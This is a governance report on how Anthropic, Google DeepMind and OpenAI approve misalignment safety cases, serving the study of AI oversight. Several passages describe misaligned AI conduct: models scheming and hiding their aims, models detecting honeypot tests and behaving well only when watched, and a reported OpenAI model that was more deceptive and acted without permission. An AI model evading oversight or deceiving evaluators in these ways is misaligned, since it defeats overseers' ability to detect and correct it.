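# Who approves misalignment safety cases at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

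## What it means to approve a misalignment safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have written safety cases for decades, and developers of the most capable AI models have adopted the idea since about 2024. Three of them, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, say they will make such a case about misalignment in certain circumstances. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) uses "misalignment" to mean that a model's goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what humans intended. The paper compares such a model to a human insider who pursues goals the organisation never set, and it calls misalignment an open scientific problem. A misalignment safety case therefore has to argue that a model will not do severe harm in this way, although nobody has a reliable method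 for ruling misalignment out.

Someone must decide whether a safety case's argument is good enough, and for now that person works inside the company or sits on a board attached to it. California's SB 53, a state law on the largest AI models, requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan. Much therefore depends on who decides, who can overrule them and who can replace them.

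### Claim, argument, evidence

A safety case has to explain why test results are enough, not just list them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes its definition from older safety engineering, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides this into four parts: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope outside which the argument no longer holds. The objective in its worked sketch is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand or more people below one in ten million. Whoever writes a safety case has the burden of proof, because the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

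A safety case concerns one system in one setting, while a safety framework is a company's published policy for handling severe risks across all its frontier models. The framework specifies when the company must make a safety case and sometimes who judges it.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments for a model's safety into four types, and later papers rely heavily on this list. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the model could not cause one given the safeguards around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would behave well even though it could cause one. A deference argument relies on the judgment of AI advisers whom people have reason to believe.

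Suppose a company wants to let a new model read and change most of its source code, including the code that trains the next model. The top claim of its safety case might be that for the next six months, with these permissions and these users, the model will not cause severe harm by pursuing aims of its own. Arguing that the model is incapable of such harm would be weak, because a model good enough to maintain the codebase is probably good enough to sabotage it. The company can argue instead that the model has no harmful aims, or that monitoring would catch it if it did.

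Evidence for the first argument, which concerns motive, comes from logs of odd conduct in daily use, studies of the model's internal workings, and "honeypot" tests, in which the model appears to have an unwatched chance to misbehave. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with the evaluation company Apollo Research gives a fair idea of what such a case must establish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that if a model did reason its way towards it, that reasoning would be detectable. The first three concern motive, and the fourth belongs to the argument from monitoring.

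That second argument relies on the controls to prevent harm even if the model is misaligned. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through an example at a fictional robotics firm whose coding agent writes software for machines that share a workspace with people. They assume that the agent may be scheming (covertly pursuing its own objectives) and ask whether oversight of its code would stop it in time. Much of the difficulty is timing, because staff need time to respond after an alarm, the model may become more capable while the case is still in force, and some of its code may already be running in products that customers own.

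### Why approval takes judgement

Inability cases are easier to judge, but still difficult. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and tests whether the model crosses them. Google DeepMind took this approach in its public case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked either the stealth or the awareness of its own situation needed for covert sabotage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a claim avoids the harder problem of proving alignment. Delaney and colleagues, who divide the subject into means, motive and opportunity, expect arguments from lack of means, such as these, to weaken first as models improve.

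A model's motives are hard to assess because a misaligned model that hides its aims would also behave well. Evidence *E* supports a claim *C* to the extent that *E* is more likely if *C* is true than if it is false, as measured by the ratio P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*). Let *C* be "the model has no harmful aims" and let *E* be a clean record over a thousand honeypot tests. Suppose that a model without harmful aims would produce the clean record with probability 0.99. If a misaligned model would do so with probability 0.10, the ratio is about 10 and the clean record is strong evidence for *C*. But if a misaligned model can usually tell a test from real work and behaves well whenever it suspects one, the second probability might be 0.95. The ratio would then be about 1.04, and the clean record would provide almost no evidence for *C*, even after a thousand tests.

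These figures are invented, but a real approver has to judge the second probability, and the honeypot tests can't supply it. Developers can measure how often a model seems to notice that it is being tested. OpenAI has proposed that they do this during training and set thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such measurements narrow the range of plausible values but still leave the approver to make a judgment. The external reviewers of the DeepMind case also reasoned about likelihoods, but they declined to give point estimates in their main text, even though the claim they were reviewing was about abilities, partly because the numbers would have been so subjective.

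Monitoring is easier to test experimentally, since a company can have its own testers try to slip sabotage past the monitors, but someone still has to judge whether the testers were as resourceful as the model will be. Delaney and colleagues think arguments from opportunity are strongest when the developer repeats such tests regularly. They also call relying on controls alone a fragile defence against a powerful misaligned model.

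The standard for approval can be absolute, like the one-in-ten-million figure above, or marginal, meaning that it considers only the risk a model adds to what already exists. Delaney and colleagues favour a version of the marginal standard for internal use, comparing the new system with AI systems and tools already available to the public. If systems already on the market are dangerous, a new model may pass the marginal standard and fail the absolute one on the same evidence.

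### The people around a case

The author writes the case, and the reviewer looks for faults in it. The work may not proceed without the approver's consent. The overseer examines decisions made by others and sometimes has the power to reverse them. A fifth role is to appoint and remove the people in the other four. At the three companies, these roles fall to executives, boards and standing groups. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), which tabulates the companies' 2025 rules, includes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust among them.

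One person can hold several roles, and documents use verbs such as "approve" loosely. In the process that Buhl and colleagues propose, one team produces the case, an internal review team evaluates and approves it, and leadership then decides. If leadership may decide against the review team, then in the strict sense the team advises and leadership approves, however the flow chart labels their roles. To override is to set aside somebody else's recommendation or decision, which can be within the rules, as when a chief executive rejects an adviser's recommendation.

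*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains why someone other than the author should review a safety case. Developers who write their own cases are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicted incentives. Approvers, in turn, may sign a case they have not understood. Feakins and colleagues use the safety engineers' term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion. Barrett and colleagues add that deadlines and AI-written documents make the problem worse, because a coherent case no longer proves that any human understood it. They propose that decision-makers show that they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They have designed tests for this but have not yet evaluated how well the tests work.

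Whether a reviewer or approver can say no also depends on independence, which has four parts here.

A reviewer's pay and shareholding matter, because a reviewer who holds the company's stock loses money if a refusal delays a profitable model. A reviewer who reports to the head of the product under review is also badly placed to stop it. Moving safety staff to another part of the company does not necessarily help. Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs. The advocacy group Blueprint for Free Speech reported fears that the team would lose access as well as independence in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* (August 2026).

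OpenAI's outside assessors may get extensive access to information, but this gives them no vote on whether a model goes ahead. Under the November 2026 agreements, they may see, depending on the assessment, saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The last factor is security of tenure, meaning how hard it is to dismiss the reviewers, reassign them or dissolve their group. A well-informed reviewer who owns no shares and can go directly to the board is still weak if the person they refuse can then replace them.

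### When the reviewers say no and the chief executive says yes

Reviewers and executives will agree most of the time, and then it hardly matters who holds the formal power to approve a misalignment safety case. It matters when the internal reviewers find a case inadequate and the chief executive wants to proceed, so the main question is what the rules require in that situation.

If the reviewers object to a safety case, the strongest rule stops the work until they or some higher body consent. A weaker rule lets the chief executive proceed but requires him or her to record the reasons and tell the board, which at least gives an overseer something to act on. A still weaker rule lets the chief executive proceed without telling anyone else about the objection. If the rules are silent, the chief executive can presumably proceed under the ordinary authority of the job. A chief executive who cannot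 override the reviewers may still be able to replace them or amend the rule.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. It also says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its advisory group and overseen by a board committee, but the word "may" leaves open when that review is compulsory.

### Training, internal use, release

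The same disagreement can arise over three decisions: whether to continue a training run, whether to let the company's own staff and systems use the model (internal deployment), and whether to release it to the public. A body may control one of these and have no say in the others.

In December 2025, the evaluation organisation METR reviewed twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had only deployment conditions, and Magic and NVIDIA had only development conditions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions that METR read.

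OpenAI's documents show how coverage can vary within one company. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies its risk process to models deployed externally and only "in some cases" to those used internally. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives guidelines for training that do not extend to internal or external deployment. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It also says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

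Approval that covers only release can come too late, because a model with access to a company's code can do damage while it is in internal use. Delaney and colleagues record that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Feakins and colleagues object more broadly to developers writing a safety case only when a system is ready to deploy, because safety engineers start a case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. On this view, a company has to renew its approval. Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer submit an updated case within 14 days if a change in the model or its permissions undermines the old one.

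A decision not to release a model can leave open whether to keep training from the same base. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go ahead without permission. The company still hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

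### What the evidence can show

Written rules show what a company has promised, and a careful reader can apply the disagreement test to them, but they cannot show whether anyone follows them. Charters, contracts and statutes show who has the legal power to appoint, remove or overrule, which may differ from what a safety framework implies. A company's own records and reports can show that a review took place and what it concluded, but the company chooses what to publish. Testimony and press reports sometimes reveal the arguments behind a decision, but they usually rely on people with an interest in how it is portrayed. Outside assessors can test the quality of a case, but only as far as their access allows.

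None of this directly shows whether a body would refuse under pressure. An approver that has never rejected a case may have seen only sound cases or may not have dared to refuse, and its record would look the same either way. Even a decision to stop a launch can be weak evidence. thezvi reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision not to ship GPT-6.1 Astra as normal course, since the model would not have served users well. If that is right, the researchers who raised concerns and the executive who could have dismissed them wanted the same thing. Stronger evidence would be reviewers stopping a launch that mattered a great deal to the chief executive.

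## Anthropic's written rules: the Responsible Scaling Officer, chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy introduced in September 2023 and now in its third major version. Under the policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a safety argument is good enough. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of a decision after it is made, but in one situation both must consent. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The last of these, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

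### The affirmative case in version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, required a misalignment safety case, which it called an "affirmative case", once a model crossed a capability threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crossed this threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced those risks to acceptable levels, though Anthropic put no figure on "acceptable". It would draw on evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, and on safeguards such as monitoring.

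Version 2.2 had no separate procedure for approving an affirmative case, but Anthropic listed the case among the "Required Safeguards" for AI R&D-4 and had a procedure for judging whether those were in place. In a Safeguards Report, staff would argue that the company had met its requirements and recommend whether to deploy. The chief executive and the officer would then make "the ultimate determination". Anthropic wrote this procedure for ASL-3, a package of protections against misuse of its models and theft of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The natural reading of the policy is that the procedure also covered the affirmative case, though no rule explicitly said so.

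Experts inside and outside the company commented on these reports, but their comments generally served to improve later reports. The chief executive and the officer would "likely" ask for comments in advance only if a decision involved "high-stakes issues", so a reviewer who thought a case inadequate could not count on being heard before the decision.

If the two executives decided to proceed, they had to send the board and the Trust their decision, the report and the feedback "before moving forward". This gave both bodies a chance to object before the company acted, but not the power to veto the decision. The executives also had to approve the safeguards again at least once a year.

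It is less clear what would have happened if an affirmative case had failed. Anthropic promised to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that its safeguards were sufficient, but the detailed steps covered only ASL-3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures, and if those were inadequate, the company would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of comparable or stronger models until it met the ASL-3 security standard. Under a footnote, meeting that standard was enough by itself for training to continue. Anthropic could therefore arguably have kept training with strong security and a weak argument about misalignment, although the policy's opening promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards suggests otherwise.

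Nobody had to settle the question, because Anthropic replaced AI R&D-4 before declaring that any model had crossed it. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) stated on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, but that ruling the threshold out was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that day. So when Anthropic changed its rules two weeks later, it was already writing something close to a misalignment safety case, which the old rules had not yet strictly required.

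### Risk Reports in version 3

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced separate reports on capabilities and safeguards with a Risk Report, which Anthropic writes every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models and certain internal ones, and must explain why the company thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and they usually consult trusted outsiders too. The report and these comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and settle any development or deployment plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they "promptly" send it to the board and the Trust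 with their decisions and the internal comments.

Compared with version 2.2, the policy strengthens internal review but weakens oversight by the board and the Trust. The two approvers now routinely receive internal criticism before they decide. The board and the Trust are told after the approval, and the phrase "before moving forward" has been removed. They can still object, but the company may already have acted.

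Anthropic has kept the affirmative case in a weaker form. It now has two lists of safeguards, one that it plans to carry out whatever its competitors do and one that it recommends for the whole industry. Making a strong argument against sabotage by a misaligned model is on the industry list. Anthropic itself undertakes to describe in its Risk Reports what its models can do and tend to do, how it monitors them and how much risk remains. It expects to meet the industry standard on sabotage too, but does not guarantee it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic no longer commits to producing an affirmative case.

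In practice, Anthropic still writes a long argument about misalignment, which rests on eight main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) for August. But the approvers now apply a different standard. Under version 2.2 they had to find that Anthropic had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, whereas under version 3.4 they have to find that the assessment is adequate and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. They could therefore approve a report that describes a serious risk of misalignment, if it describes the risk well and they think the risk is worth taking.

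Approving a Risk Report is also different from approving a model. Anthropic does not publish a report with each model release, and each report describes its models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. Some of those models will have been in use for months. If Anthropic starts using a new model internally between two reports, the next report has to discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

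Two other rules partly fill the gap. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has covered. The procedure for approving Risk Reports does not mention these separate analyses. The officer's listed duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions" on the basis of the company's risk assessments. Nothing else in the policy requires anyone's prior approval for a new model that arrives between Risk Reports, and Anthropic does not define which decisions are relevant.

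### The exception for marginal risk

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report when Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal standard, meaning that it judges its own systems against the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose.

The exception begins with the ordinary procedure, in which Anthropic's experts work out the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. It applies if the company then determines that systems such as its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, but still wants to continue, partly because its own contribution is small. The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. It must also give the benefits of continuing and list what Anthropic has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

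If the marginal analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", Anthropic requires "explicit approval of the Risk Report by the Board and LTBT" (the Long-Term Benefit Trust), in addition to approval by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Trust therefore each have a veto.

Under this wording, the two bodies approve the report. Anthropic presumably means that the decision cannot go ahead without their approval, since the requirement applies when the company is deciding to move forward. But Anthropic does not mention the model, the training run or the release in the rule, and a Risk Report may cover several models that are already in use. Anthropic also does not specify what happens to those models if the Trust refuses, or how long the two bodies have to answer.

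Under version 3.4, the board and the Trust must approve a decision only if marginal risk played a major role in it. A partial role only adds material to the report, although Williams and Freund summarise the exception as covering decisions based partly on marginal risk. Anthropic does not say who decides how large the role was. The officer probably does, because the officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer is also one of the two people whose approval would no longer be enough if the role were major.

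Marginal reasoning also suits misuse better than misalignment. An attacker who can already get help from a competitor's model gains little from a second one, so withholding the second prevents little harm. Each misaligned model, however, is a separate source of danger. Suppose, for illustration, that two developers each have a model with a 5 per cent chance, independent of the other, of causing a catastrophe by pursuing its own aims. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. The second model therefore adds 4.75 percentage points, nearly all of its own 5 per cent risk. Anthropic could still argue that less careful developers would take its place if it stopped, but a board would need different evidence to judge that argument, because it depends on how competitors would respond.

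### The Trust's role in outside review

Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave the Trust the power to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, which Anthropic must then arrange, publicly or privately. The Trust now also approves the choice of reviewers, while Anthropic only consults the board on it. Anthropic must regularly brief the Trust on training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses.

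Without such a request, Anthropic must obtain an external review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not tell whether to agree with its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each find that the second condition holds, but the first depends on what Anthropic concludes about the model. Anthropic will consider a model to have crossed the threshold if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

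That condition may no longer be remote. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written item on a Swedish news site. The item also mentions criticism of Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, which suggests that the activated part is the threshold for automated research. Activating it would change Anthropic's duties, but this evidence that it has happened is thin.

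A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation, must also have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone there. Reviewers see the full report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, though the company may divide the sections among several reviewers. They may publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality.

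External reviewers become involved late, however. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have ordinarily given their approval. The company hopes to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later. For now, reviewers can embarrass the approvers through their public comments but have no vote. The Trust can insist on a review, but the rules do not let it suspend the decision while it waits.

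### The officer

The Responsible Scaling Officer is "a designated member of staff" responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer reviews major contracts for consistency with it, makes sure that the work has enough resources, receives reports of breaches and proposes amendments. Version 2.2 also let the officer order a full assessment of a model that had not met the usual criteria for one, and limit further training if a model was just below a threshold. Version 3.4 does not list either power among the officer's duties, though Anthropic notes that the list is incomplete.

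Anthropic's policy does not name the Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. The policy does not stop the officer from holding a second job like this or owning shares in the company. It helps to have someone senior who can understand the evidence and whom a chief executive would find it awkward to ignore. But an officer who also leads research has to judge the safety of models he or she helped create, which is the conflict that separate reviewers are supposed to avoid.

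The governance rules in version 3.4 also do not specify who appoints the officer, how long the appointment lasts or who may end it. Anthropic bars external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company but places no such restriction on the person who approves the report they review.

### Amendments and reports of breaches

The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". The Trust therefore cannot veto amendments. If the two executives proposed it, the board could remove the Trust's right to approve reports that rely on marginal risk. The Trust could object when consulted, but its only other recourse would be its power over the election of directors.

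An amendment can also change when a duty begins. In version 3.4, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research to exclude a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI progress holds steady or slows overall but is still dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. The company explained that it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it has found hard to define. This reasoning may well be right, but the same threshold determines when outside review becomes compulsory, and the people who proposed the change would have their own reports reviewed.

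Anthropic must publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. Under version 2.2, it had to publish before the new version took effect.

Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. Under version 2.2, anonymous reports went to the officer, or could go to the board if they concerned the officer's own conduct. The company issued a revised reporting policy to staff in February 2026 and published it in March. The revision added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Version 3.4 guarantees staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. There is no matching rule for reports about the chief executive, and the Trust is not a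 guaranteed recipient of any report.

Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly and to protect the people who make them from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and immediate notice of any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. The company can choose whether to tell the public. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

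These channels are for reporting breaches of the policy. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer follow every step but approve a weak misalignment argument, there is no breach for an employee to report. The outside compliance review that Anthropic commissions about once a year has the same limit, since it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

Anthropic must show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with ordinary clearance. Until July 2026, the rules required Anthropic to show all of those staff the unredacted report. Anthropic said it made the change because the company had grown and some of the material was sensitive.

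### The dispute over the 2026 rewrite

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) argued that the old policy had run into three problems. First, the company had expected thresholds to be clear, but tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. In one report, the research organisation RAND describes the highest of its security standards as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to comply, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

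Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund identify another problem with the old scheme, one that matters more for misalignment than the physical security of data centres does. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The February 2026 entry on Opus 4.6 shows how easily this incentive could have affected the decision, because Anthropic was relying on evidence it called subjective to decide whether it owed an affirmative case at all. There is no sign that it decided in bad faith, and it published a sabotage report anyway. But a rule gives little protection if it applies only once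 the company declares that a threshold has been crossed and the company would prefer not to.

The main criticism of the policy's third version is that it removed the duty to stop. In a list of complaints about Anthropic that appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin wrote that this version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, deploying without adequate safeguards would have looked like a broken promise and attracted public scrutiny. They expect that a report that admits to a high risk and justifies going ahead will not cause the same reaction.

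Williams and Freund quote Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describing the biggest change as a move away from "implied" commitments to pause. "Implied" understates the security commitment in version 2.2, where Anthropic wrote that it would pause training until it met the standard. The word is about right for misalignment, since the link between a failed affirmative case and a halt to training rested on general language. A footnote in version 2.2 also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund were less worried than other critics, partly because of this footnote and partly because they had never thought the company was likely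 to pause.

Anthropic responded in version 3.1, in April 2026, by clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and in version 3.4 it says that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. It makes two firmer commitments about highly capable models. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it at least matches their efforts to reduce risk. Outside these two situations, Anthropic can choose whether to pause, whereas it previously had something closer to an obligation to do so.

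Amodei answered Calvin in person and at length. According to thezvi, he offered a list of his own, including California's SB 53, the delay of the Mythos model and the company's extensive safety reports. These are evidence that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, but they do not restore a rule that would bind it when it is unwilling. Amodei (2026) himself writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and under version 3.4 that depends mostly on Anthropic's willingness.

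Williams and Freund came round to a more favourable view because they think it better to admit constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly because they cover internal models. However, they note that Anthropic still largely assesses itself, and suggest that it could require the board's consent before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. Anthropic could have adopted this requirement regardless of what competitors did, so the collective-action argument does not justify leaving it out. Anthropic itself holds that, in the long run, third parties should decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

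Under the old policy, which included a duty to stop, anyone inside Anthropic who objected to a safety case could argue that the case had failed and that the company was therefore bound by its promise to restrict the model. Now that the duty is gone, they have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that the risk outweighs the benefits.

### If the reviewers object

If Anthropic's internal reviewers conclude that a Risk Report fails to show that the danger from misalignment is low, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer can still approve it together. They must then send the reviewers' comments to the board and the Trust along with their decision. The directors can use whatever authority they have over a chief executive, and the Trust can demand an external review, which may take a month or more. The policy gives neither body the right to delay the decision in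 the meantime.

The outcome is less clear if the officer sides with the reviewers. The report goes to both executives for approval, and on a plain reading either can block it by refusing. But Anthropic's rules don't set out how to resolve a disagreement between them. Under a footnote in version 2.2, the company would follow the judgement of the officer or the chief executive on ambiguous passages, which doesn't help when the two disagree. Under version 3.4, the officer decides questions of interpretation, which strengthens the officer's position for as long as he or she keeps the job. Amodei could not easily amend the rule instead, because a change needs the board's approval and, on the same plain reading, the officer's support.

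The exception for marginal risk is the only rule under which work must wait for the consent of someone other than these two executives. In this hypothetical disagreement, however, Amodei would more likely maintain that the report's argument is sound and the risk from misalignment is low. The reviewers would disagree, but he would not need the approval of the board or the Trust because he would not be relying on the exception.

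## Google DeepMind's written rules: safety councils and launch review

Google DeepMind has a clearer rule than Anthropic about which deployments must wait for approval, but it does not identify the approver. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, allows some uses of a model to begin only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. An earlier version named three councils, but for a different decision. A separate Google report describes a forum that approves model releases.

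Rijo reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) that version 3.1 was still the newest edition the company listed on 23 September. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still used a type of threshold introduced in version 3.1.

### When a model needs a safety case

Google DeepMind sorts dangerous abilities into two tiers. At a critical capability level, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. At a tracked capability level, which version 3.1 added, the harm would be significant but not severe. Misalignment and automated AI research share one tracked level and two critical ones.

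A model reaches the tracked level, called "stealth and situational awareness", when it understands its own deployment and can get round basic oversight so well that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company then periodically assesses the residual risk, considering the model's tendencies and capabilities, the quality of the defences and how Google's own staff use the model. The company does not require a safety case, but if the risk from internal use is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

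A safety case is required once a model reaches either of the two critical levels, which both concern AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of "any team" of Google researchers who improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and the first reading would require a safety case much sooner.

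A model could therefore be very good at evading its overseers and still not need a safety case, as long as it met none of the AI research thresholds. The two previous versions had a second stealth level, for models that could undermine control even while people monitored their outputs. Google DeepMind had no safeguard ready for that level and described developing one as future work. Version 3.1 removed the level, so such a model gets periodic assessments unless it also meets one of the research thresholds.

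Tests can suggest that a model is close to the acceleration level, but the model reaches it only by actually speeding up research, so Google will already have been using the model internally when the safety case is due. Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) included models that "can" speed up research this much, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Seven months later, version 3.0 removed both the word and the example. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below each critical level so that staff can prepare, and it may apply safeguards early. But an alert leads to a response plan, and the safety case isn't due until the model reaches the critical level.

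### What has to wait

Once a model has reached any of these three levels, external deployments and "high-risk internal deployments" require the governance function's prior consent. At the two research levels, the function must consider the safety case when deciding.

A high-risk internal deployment is one in which Google employees use a model for work that could enable a severe threat. The company's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, had instead covered "large scale" internal deployments, without defining the term. The new wording covers a small team that lets a model rewrite training code, which the old wording might have missed. It probably excludes a model that thousands of employees use for routine work. Google DeepMind does not specify who decides whether a deployment is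 high-risk.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind had extended its reviews to internal use because models this capable might act without direction, and developers would probably build them into AI development and deployment.

The internal rule may take effect late. It applies only to a model that has reached one of the levels, and the only full capability assessment with a fixed deadline is due before a new model's first external deployment. Staff can test earlier, and Google DeepMind commits to running its risk process "as appropriate" throughout development. But a new model could work on Google's training code for months before anyone had to check whether that work needed approval.

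The approver also has wide discretion. Safeguards are adequate if they have reduced the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level", but the rules give no figure for that level. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

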